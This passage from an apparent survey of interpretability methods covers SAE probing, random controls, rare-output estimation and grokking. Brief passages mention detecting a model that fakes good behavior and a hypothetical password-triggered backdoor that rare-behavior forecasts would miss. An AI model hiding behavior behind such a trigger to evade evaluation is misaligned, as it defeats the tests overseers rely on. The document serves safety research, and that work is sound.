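The probing results are still some evidence against the explanation. Researchers had predicted that SAE features would have an advantage on scarce and shifted data because they believed the features were the model's own concepts, and the advantage did not appear. The prediction also depended on other assumptions, some of which a commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post argued were false. The commenter argued that even an ideal SAE, with a clear feature for everything the model represents at a layer, might lose to logistic regression. The team used the same layer for nearly all tasks, and a model may represent a concept at another layer or not at all. In that case, logistic regression can combine many weakly related features, which a probe limited to a few features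 cannot do. One respondent agreed that testing several layers would be fairer but doubted that it would make much difference.

This reflects a disagreement about what SAEs are for. Kantamneni and Engels regard progress on practical tasks as the main real-world evidence of whether a technique works. Smith and colleagues hold a similar view, partly because they doubt that a model has one true set of concepts to find. For them, a rough description is good enough if it helps with a task such as detecting a model that fakes good behavior. Still, Kantamneni and Engels note that many scientific advances took years to become useful, and Smith and colleagues say it is very hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one.

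The commenter thought SAEs were mainly for finding out how a model works when nobody knows in advance what to look for. A probe can't do this, because someone has to choose its concept and collect labels first. On this view, losing at classification matters mainly to people who wanted SAEs for classification. Jørgensen and Hansen also think SAEs are useful in research, where steering can confirm that a label is right and not an accident of one dataset.

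Even when the aim is scientific, an explanation needs tests it could fail. Kantamneni and Engels suggest one that suits SAEs better, in which researchers have to do a lot of interpretability work in a short time. The question-mark feature would have helped on such a test, since the DeepMind team were not sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

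## Random networks and random features as controls

An interpretability method should find nothing when there is nothing to find. Researchers can test this with a random control, repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights or with random directions in place of the ones they discovered. Only the part of the original result that exceeds the random control counts as evidence.

In the toy example, a linear probe read feature B perfectly from a trained network that used only A. Suppose a researcher trains the same probe on an untrained unit with random weights of 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. The unit's weighted sum is 0 when both features are absent and 0.9 when both are present, so the probe again reads B perfectly. The researcher therefore can't tell from the trained network's perfect score what training taught it.

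### Saliency maps and probes

Saliency maps are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones and found that some kinds of map barely changed. If a map outlines a bird just as clearly after the classifier can no longer recognize birds, the outline can't explain how the classifier recognized it. The map may only be following edges in the picture.

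Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomized the labels instead of the network. Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word from a language model's activations. It might succeed because the activations encode grammar, or because the probe has enough weights to memorize which words are nouns. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by memorizing each word's label.

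Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. A large probe that scores 0.95 on grammar and 0.90 on the random labels has a selectivity of 0.05. A linear probe that scores 0.93 and 0.70 has a selectivity of 0.23, so its result is better evidence that the activations encode grammar, even though its accuracy on grammar is lower.

### Random Transformers and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Transformers with random weights. These SAEs got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs from a trained Transformer, and they can reconstruct activations about as well.

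A likely reason is that text keeps much of its structure as it passes through a random network. The network still produces different activations for "baseball" and "piano", so an SAE can contain a feature that responds to "baseball", and a language model can accurately describe the texts that activate it. That description is not evidence that the network has learned anything about baseball.

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse. They kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the feature's direction. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

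- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** training adjusts everything, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Overall, the restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. To measure interpretability, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to guess which texts activate it, so random guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept from a single feature. Causal editing replaces the feature values for Paris, for example, with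 those for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French, and the score is the average of success on these two parts.

The table gives averages over three runs for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
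| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No restricted version matched the trained SAE on everything. The probing figure in the summary comes from the version with a frozen decoder, and the editing figure comes from the one with a soft-frozen decoder. Across models, layers and SAE types, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

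The frozen decoder's probing score shows that probing hardly depends on the decoder's directions, but not that random features are enough. A probe uses each feature's activation, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder had trained on 500 million tokens. The frozen encoder is closer to a set of random features, and it scored 0.638. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will match a concept by chance.

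The soft-frozen decoder is only loosely constrained, because a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Let r be the random starting direction and f a feature of the model at right angles to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, so the decoder may have learned a good deal about f. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which limits the similarity with f to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681, compared with about 0.55 for completely fixed directions. Small learned adjustments therefore seem to account for most of the editing performance.

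An edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages two results and such an edit fails to move Paris to Japan but leaves the language unchanged. At the other two layers tested, one of them in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53. If a random dictionary scores close to the trained one at those layers, that is mostly evidence that neither can make the edit.

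Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs, and the numbers support that reading. On the probing test in the table, the frozen decoder achieved 87 percent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. A probing score of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions, because a dictionary of random directions achieves most of that score.

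### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 places, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to respond.

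Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a harder-to-fix version of the same problem. They correlated the activations of a randomly initialized BERT with whether movie reviews were positive. Some of the correlations looked significant, but a correction for multiple tests should remove them, as it does for the salmon. Such a correction doesn't remove a probe's success on a random network, because the activations do contain information about the words in the review.

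One proposal treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first declares which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error over those questions. A limited number of runs of the network gives only an estimate of that explanation, so the researcher should report how uncertain the estimate is. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme, since it equals one minus the average error when the questions are about the effects of swapping activations between inputs.

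The estimate then has to beat random computation. The researcher applies the same method to B networks with random weights and counts how many of them score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

For example, a sentiment probe might score 0.80 on the trained network. If none of 20 random networks reaches 0.80, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of them reach it, p is 3/21, or 0.14, and the result could easily be due to chance. The probe's advantage over guessing, 0.80 against 0.50, is the same in both cases.

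The 1 in the formula counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be one more random network, so with 20 random networks, each of the 21 would be equally likely to have the best score. The test is valid for any B, but the smallest possible p is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.01 with 100.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test with 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers, where their margin over probes on random networks was much smaller than their margin over guessing.

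In a third experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another small language model. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The final trained layers predicted location better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so the trained layers add information about location. But a researcher who compared them only with guessing would have credited them with location information that was already in the word vectors.

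### A trace of fine-tuning that random features also detect

Random controls can also test the parts of a claim separately. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied how supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changes its activations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 900 examples of calling software functions.

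One study used SAEs at two layers and linked a feature in the earlier layer to one in the later layer if both tended to be strongly active on the same texts. It kept the 10,000 strongest links for each version of the model. Fine-tuning replaced about 300 of these links. That number means little by itself, because two copies fine-tuned identically except for the random seed also differed by about 185 links.

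The repeated runs serve as a control. All four fine-tuned copies were further from the original model than any two of them were from each other, and the result held on Llama-3.1-8B. As with the salmon test, the number of runs limits how strong the evidence can be. Chen and colleagues prove that k runs can give a p-value no smaller than 1/(k + 1), so four runs cannot give one below 0.2, however large the effect. They later made 20 runs, all of which passed, giving a p-value of at most 1/21.

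They also replaced the SAE with random directions, with the same dictionary size and number of active features. The random dictionary detected the change too. This check used a single random draw, and it compared the change with repeated runs of a different training method, which is a weaker comparison than repeated runs of the same method.

Chen and colleagues mainly claim that fine-tuning reliably changes which activations occur together, and this claim is more secure if it doesn't depend on how they trained the SAE. The same independence would have weakened a claim that fine-tuning altered the model's learned concepts. The trained SAE is still necessary for naming what changed, because a random direction has no description of what it responds to. For example, most of the weight of the links that fine-tuning removed went to a single feature that responds to numbers, whitespace and markup.

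A similar control ruled out the claim that training with rewards is why a few features receive most of the link weight in the fine-tuned models. In the original model, which had no such training, the top 1 percent of active features already received 42.7 percent of the weight.

### Matching the control to the claim

A useful control matches the real analysis in everything except the thing the researcher claims. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give a good example. They automatically sorted features of Gemma-2-2B into labeled groups, such as features for Texas and features that make the model say "Austin". To test the labels, they suppressed one state's groups, amplified another's, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the second state's capital.

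Random features served as a control, because any large disturbance might change an answer. Each random set matched the labeled set in size and in distribution across layers, but contained only features from outside the labeled groups. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the labeled groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 states, and the random sets did so for none.

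This control has a weakness, because random features may have little influence on the answer whatever their meaning. Birardi and Paulo therefore added a second control that chose the most influential features regardless of their labels. It succeeded for only 6 of the 49 states. In the larger experiment, which covered every pair of states and three other subjects, they also searched for the best amplification strength for the random sets, as they did for the labeled groups, and kept the best result. Otherwise, the labeled groups could have done better just because they had more attempts.

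The controls show that arbitrary features, or arbitrary influential ones, would not have worked. They don't show that the model normally finds capitals in the way the labels suggest, because amplifying features that promote the word "Austin" nearly supplies the answer.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, grade claims about a feature on a scale that runs from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. As with Pearl's levels, a successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom, and the appropriate control depends on the claim:

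| Claim | Control | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training created this information | Random weights throughout | Architecture, texts, method |
| The layers add it to the word vectors | Random layers | Trained word vectors |
| The activations encode grammar | A random label for each word | Activations and probe |
| The SAE's directions matter | Random directions | Size of the dictionary, trained encoder |
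| These features change the answer | Other features | Number, layers, search for the best strength |
| Fine-tuning caused the difference | Repeated fine-tuning runs | Data and training settings |

A control can be too easy or too hard to beat. A network with entirely random weights is too easy a control for testing whether the layers compute location, because the trained network also has trained word vectors. If the claim is only that an SAE learns useful activation patterns, an SAE with a frozen decoder is too hard a control, because it learns them too.

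Many of these controls need little computation. Méloux and colleagues point out that shuffling labels, randomizing one part of the network or randomly rotating the activations requires no retraining. A model's size is therefore a weak reason to omit them.

### Why passing is a low bar

Beating a random control shows only that an explanation does better than one based on a random network or random features. A simple baseline may still do about as well as the explanation, as word counts did against SAE features in AxBench.

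Nor does beating the control show that the network uses the information a probe reads, which may be a by-product of training.

In their study of fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues corrupted the earlier-layer features that were unique to the fine-tuned model's links. With 10,000 links, this changed the fine-tuned model's output 12 times as much on average as corrupting random features that were active equally often. Those features clearly matter to the output, but if fine-tuning had given the model a new mechanism, they should also matter more in the fine-tuned model than in the original, relative to the features unique to the original's links. At two of the three numbers of links tested, the difference went the other way, and the third test failed a quality check set in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that the pattern of activations changed, but do not claim that the mechanism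 did.

A random control also can't help us choose between two explanations that both beat it. Suppose the two-copy network also has some idle units. An explanation that keeps only the first copy and ablates everything else reproduces every output, and so does one that keeps only the second. Both easily beat an explanation made of randomly chosen idle units, which never outputs 1. Méloux and colleagues use almost the same network to show that preferring smaller explanations doesn't help, because the two are equally small.

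Patching a 1 into either copy when the input is 0 does expose the account that leaves out that copy, because the account predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. These interventions were easy to choose because the network is so small. In a large network, where backup paths may be active only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations.

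## Estimating average and rare behavior without sampling

Many questions about a network concern its overall behavior rather than its response to a single input or intervention. A developer may want to know a network's average error on some kind of data, or how often a chatbot will give dangerous instructions. Developers usually estimate these quantities by sampling, which means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. Sampling requires no explanation of the network, so it is the baseline for any method meant to derive overall behavior from a network's workings.

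Sampling is a strong baseline for estimating average behavior. If the output varies from input to input with standard deviation σ, the average over n sampled inputs typically differs from the true average by about σ/√n. For a behavior that occurs half the time, σ is 0.5, so 100 inputs give an error of about 0.05 and 10,000 inputs give 0.005. A larger network takes more compute per run, but the number of runs needed stays the same.

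Sampling works badly for rare behavior. A behavior with probability p appears once on average in 1/p runs, and there is a 37 percent chance that it won't appear in them at all. Estimating p to within about 10 percent takes 100/p runs, which is 100 million if p is one in a million. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

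If a rare behavior has probability p, guessing zero without running the model gives a squared error of p², while estimating p from n runs gives an expected squared error of about p/n. Guessing zero is therefore more accurate on average than sampling with fewer than 1/p runs. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* also points out that guessing zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms. It is still a bad guess for a developer, because a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions on one query in a million will do so about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

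The toy unit that could learn either A or B shows how knowing the weights can help. Suppose that A and B now occur independently, each on one input in a thousand. A unit with weights (0.5, 0.5) outputs 1 only when both are present, which happens on one input in a million. Someone who knows the weights can calculate this with one multiplication, whereas sampling would take about a million runs to produce a single 1. The calculation also requires knowing how often A and B occur together. If they always did, as in the original training data, the answer would be one in a thousand.

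### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to develop algorithms that apply this kind of reasoning to large networks. It aims to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and hopes to train models until the estimate is acceptably small.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the three takes about 3 million.

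Mathematicians make similar estimates. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ask how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. About one in a billion integers of that size is prime, and the range contains 1,000 billion integers, so the answer should be about 1,000. This is an estimate rather than a proof, and someone who noticed an overlooked pattern in the primes would have to revise it.

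ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that every set of weights has an explanation, not much longer than the weights themselves, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. If N runs give a squared error of σ²/N, the algorithm must match or beat that error in about the time those runs take.

The explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the network's input into two parts, c and x. The algorithm must estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, so the explanation has to help with many different values of c.

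ARC also has a version of the conjecture that uses the training history, because an explanation would be useless if nobody could find it. For any training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that takes about as long as training and has access to the same random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. It would build up the explanation while training builds up the network.

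ARC also requires the algorithm to be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a simple argument suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm then finds that the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has not deduced that the other inputs behave like the ones it checked.

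ARC argues that a good explanation makes up for the lack of samples. For example, a circuit that reads 100 bits might output 1 on 49 percent of inputs when a simple argument suggests 50 percent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because only the first 10 bits matter, an explanation that includes this fact lets the algorithm check all 1,024 combinations of those bits instead.

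ARC has not proved the principle, and it acknowledges that the statement isn't fully formal, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The explanations may also be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation must compress, and by that standard these would hardly count as explanations. They would still have to pass the test of prediction. A summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

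### Wide random networks

The most detailed evidence for the principle comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function to each unit. The weights were random, and each number in an input came from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The task was to estimate one particular network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

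Their method describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For two units X and Y, the average of XY equals the product of their means plus their covariance. The third-order cumulant of a single unit is the average of (X − mean)³, which is positive if the distribution has a long tail on the right. All cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

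The algorithm picks a maximum order K and passes the cumulants through the network:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix W, it turns the means μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ, and transforms the higher cumulants in a similar way.
3. At each layer of activation functions, it approximates the cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs.
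4. After the last layer, it returns the mean as its estimate.

Step 2 adds no error, but step 3 does. With K = 2, the algorithm treats the input to each unit as Gaussian, which gives simple formulas for the mean and variance of the unit's output. To get the covariance of two outputs, it multiplies the covariance of the inputs by the average slopes of the two units' activation functions. Most of the experiments used the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If the inputs have mean 0, each average slope is 1/2, so the covariance of the outputs is a quarter of the covariance of the inputs. Versions with larger K add corrections for the ways the inputs differ from a Gaussian.

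For example, suppose a tiny network has independent standard Gaussian inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and output ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Each hidden unit has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If h₁ − h₂ were Gaussian, the average output would be 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because h₁ − h₂ is exactly 0 on a quarter of inputs, which doesn't happen with a Gaussian. Sampling reaches the same typical error, about 0.05, after about 120 runs.

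The method is more accurate in wider networks because each unit adds up more terms, and sums of many terms are close to Gaussian. In a network with n units per layer, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight.

Wu and colleagues proved that sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, for errors of about 1/n² or smaller. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so the method may do badly on an unusual network.

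They also tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The error grows roughly as the depth to the power K, whereas sampling error doesn't depend on depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

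The advantage also shrinks when measured in seconds, because a small share of the arithmetic runs inefficiently and takes up most of the program's time. The program still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and Wu and colleagues expect that better code would close most of the gap.

The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that an output was 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a probability. They compared the algorithm with sampling that used about the same amount of arithmetic, enough for 5,695 runs. For probabilities around 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about two in a million, the algorithm's relative error was below 30 percent, while sampling did worse than guessing zero. For probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695, the algorithm did no better than guessing zero either.

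None of this shows that the method works on trained networks, whose weights contain the learned patterns that interpretability researchers want to explain. Wu and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for networks at initialization, before training. They also used their estimates in place of samples to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than the ordinary method, which they suggest may be because the network stopped being random as it learned.

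They propose treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. They expect to need the training history to identify the structure. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of the inputs, and nobody has one for ordinary text or photographs.

ARC has reported some progress on trained two-layer networks, but much of its recent work still concerns random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers tasks such as estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has. ARC has also launched a contest with AIcrowd, a competition host, to improve the algorithms for random networks.

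### Rare outputs of trained language models

Wu and Hilton tested estimates of rare outputs on trained Transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, in which each token is independent of the others. The methods had to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be much use.

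Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces the target token exactly when the input starts with "zebra", which happens on one input in a million. If a researcher makes half of the inputs start with "zebra", half of the runs will produce the target. Each of those runs counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million, instead of 1, so the average over all runs is one in a million, the true rate.

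In a real model, the researcher has to find the equivalent of "zebra". Wu and Hilton used gradients to estimate how replacing a token would change the target's logit. One of their methods adjusts the probability of each token separately, and it worked better on the smaller models. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk through possible inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens, and it worked better on the larger models.

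The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations, without needing an input that produces the target. The main version records the last activations on n random inputs and splits each into a part along a chosen direction and the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations (about 4.3 billion for n = 65,536), and counts how many would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent. If they tend to be large together, for instance, the combinations won't contain the right share of extreme cases.

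Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so a perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. On this measure, both versions of importance sampling beat the extrapolation. The extrapolation beat a simpler version, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one and did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

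Extrapolation could still outperform importance sampling when nobody can find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that leads to a particular output is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But if we know that the outputs behave like random strings, we can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

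Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same small language models and tokens and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens there too. Wu and Hilton had removed the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a forecaster would not have those probabilities in practice.

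A newly proposed method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, and replaces the others with slightly altered copies of the ones it kept. It repeats this with a stricter threshold each round until the activations produce the target. If it keeps one in ten activations in each of six rounds, the estimated probability of the target is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

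When errors in either direction count about equally, the new method usually does best. When underestimates count much more, the original extrapolation does better, because it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. The new method also assumes a distribution of activations that does not perfectly match the real one. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates, mostly on the hexadecimal strings, to this mismatch.

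All these tests concern one token on artificial inputs. Parulekar and Liu also describe work on whole answers by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often a model would answer a given query harmfully. They steer the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then reweight the answers to recover their frequency in the original model. This needs far fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and the steering vector doesn't need to explain anything.

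### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare behavior without using the model's weights or activations. A model may refuse a query almost every time and still have a small probability of complying. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. Even if a test of 1,000 queries produces no harmful answer, these probabilities show how close the worst queries came to producing one.

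To extrapolate, they turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extreme values tend toward under fairly general conditions. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is roughly a straight line for high ψ:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

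They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. On the original scale, this means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast keeps shrinking it by a third:

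| Number of queries | Worst elicitation probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model per query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

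The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of 10 in 86 percent of cases.

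The forecast uses only a hundredth of the queries, but it assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't predict behavior on unfamiliar kinds of input. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adapts to them would break this assumption.

The forecast can also fail if a separate mechanism causes the rare behavior. Suppose a model complies whenever a query contains a certain password, which appears in one query in a million. The ten worst queries in a small test probably don't contain the password, so a forecast based on their scores would miss this risk. An explanation of the mechanism or a successful estimate from the weights could reveal it.

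### Is there a shortcut at all?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that there may be no shortcut to predicting what advanced AI will do. The essay applies the idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that some systems can be predicted only by running through every step. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without simulating the time in between, but an ecologist has no comparable formula for what an invasive species will do. On this view, the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is to run it in the exact environment where it will act, rather than to study its internals.

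The essay allows for predictions about coarse properties. For example, nobody can track each molecule in a gas, but the gas law relates its pressure to its temperature. However, such predictions may be limited in scope, and complex systems may often lack the uniform mixing that makes a gas predictable.

Several commenters replied that predicting coarse properties may be enough. One pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Another noted that people are also hard to predict in detail, yet knowing their goals and habits is very useful. A third objected to treating irreducibility as a yes-or-no property, because predictability varies by degree. The essay's author agreed that coarse predictions are possible but doubted that researchers could extract them quickly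 from a network's internals or trust them in an unknown environment.

SHA-256 shows that both sides can be right about the same system. No one knows a shortcut for finding an input that produces a given output, but it is easy to estimate how often each output occurs. The random networks also have a shortcut for estimating their average output, though not individual outputs, and that shortcut stops helping as the networks get deeper.

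It is also not always possible to run the system on the cases that matter. Some can't be set up in advance, as Hubinger pointed out, and a behavior that occurs once in a billion queries is too rare to wait for. The surrogates that imitate a model's familiar answers may miss the same rare cases.

Wu and colleagues' own conjecture is more ambitious than the reply about AlphaZero. It implies that an algorithm could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without playing any games. Playing 10,000 games between evenly matched players measures the win rate to within about half a percentage point, and the algorithm would have to match that accuracy with no more computation than the games take.

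## Modular arithmetic and predictions about new training runs

The guarantees on the estimates for wide random networks hold only before training starts. Predicting what training will do to a network requires a different kind of theory. The best-known successes are with networks that learn to add, which are small enough that researchers can train hundreds of them.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

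In modular addition, the total starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113, where 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. Nanda and colleagues kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them (epochs), its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues, who first reported this delayed generalization, called it grokking. It is surprising because the training error was already close to zero, which seemed to leave nothing to learn.

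### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It turns each number a into a rotation by the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. Rotating by a and then by b is the same as rotating by a + b, and full turns make no difference, which takes care of the modulus. The steps are:

1. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
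2. Its attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies, and the total is the logit of c.

For example, take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a rotation of 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7 degrees. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of 0.97. These belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees, which is two units. Steps 3 and 4 then score the seven possible answers:

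| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

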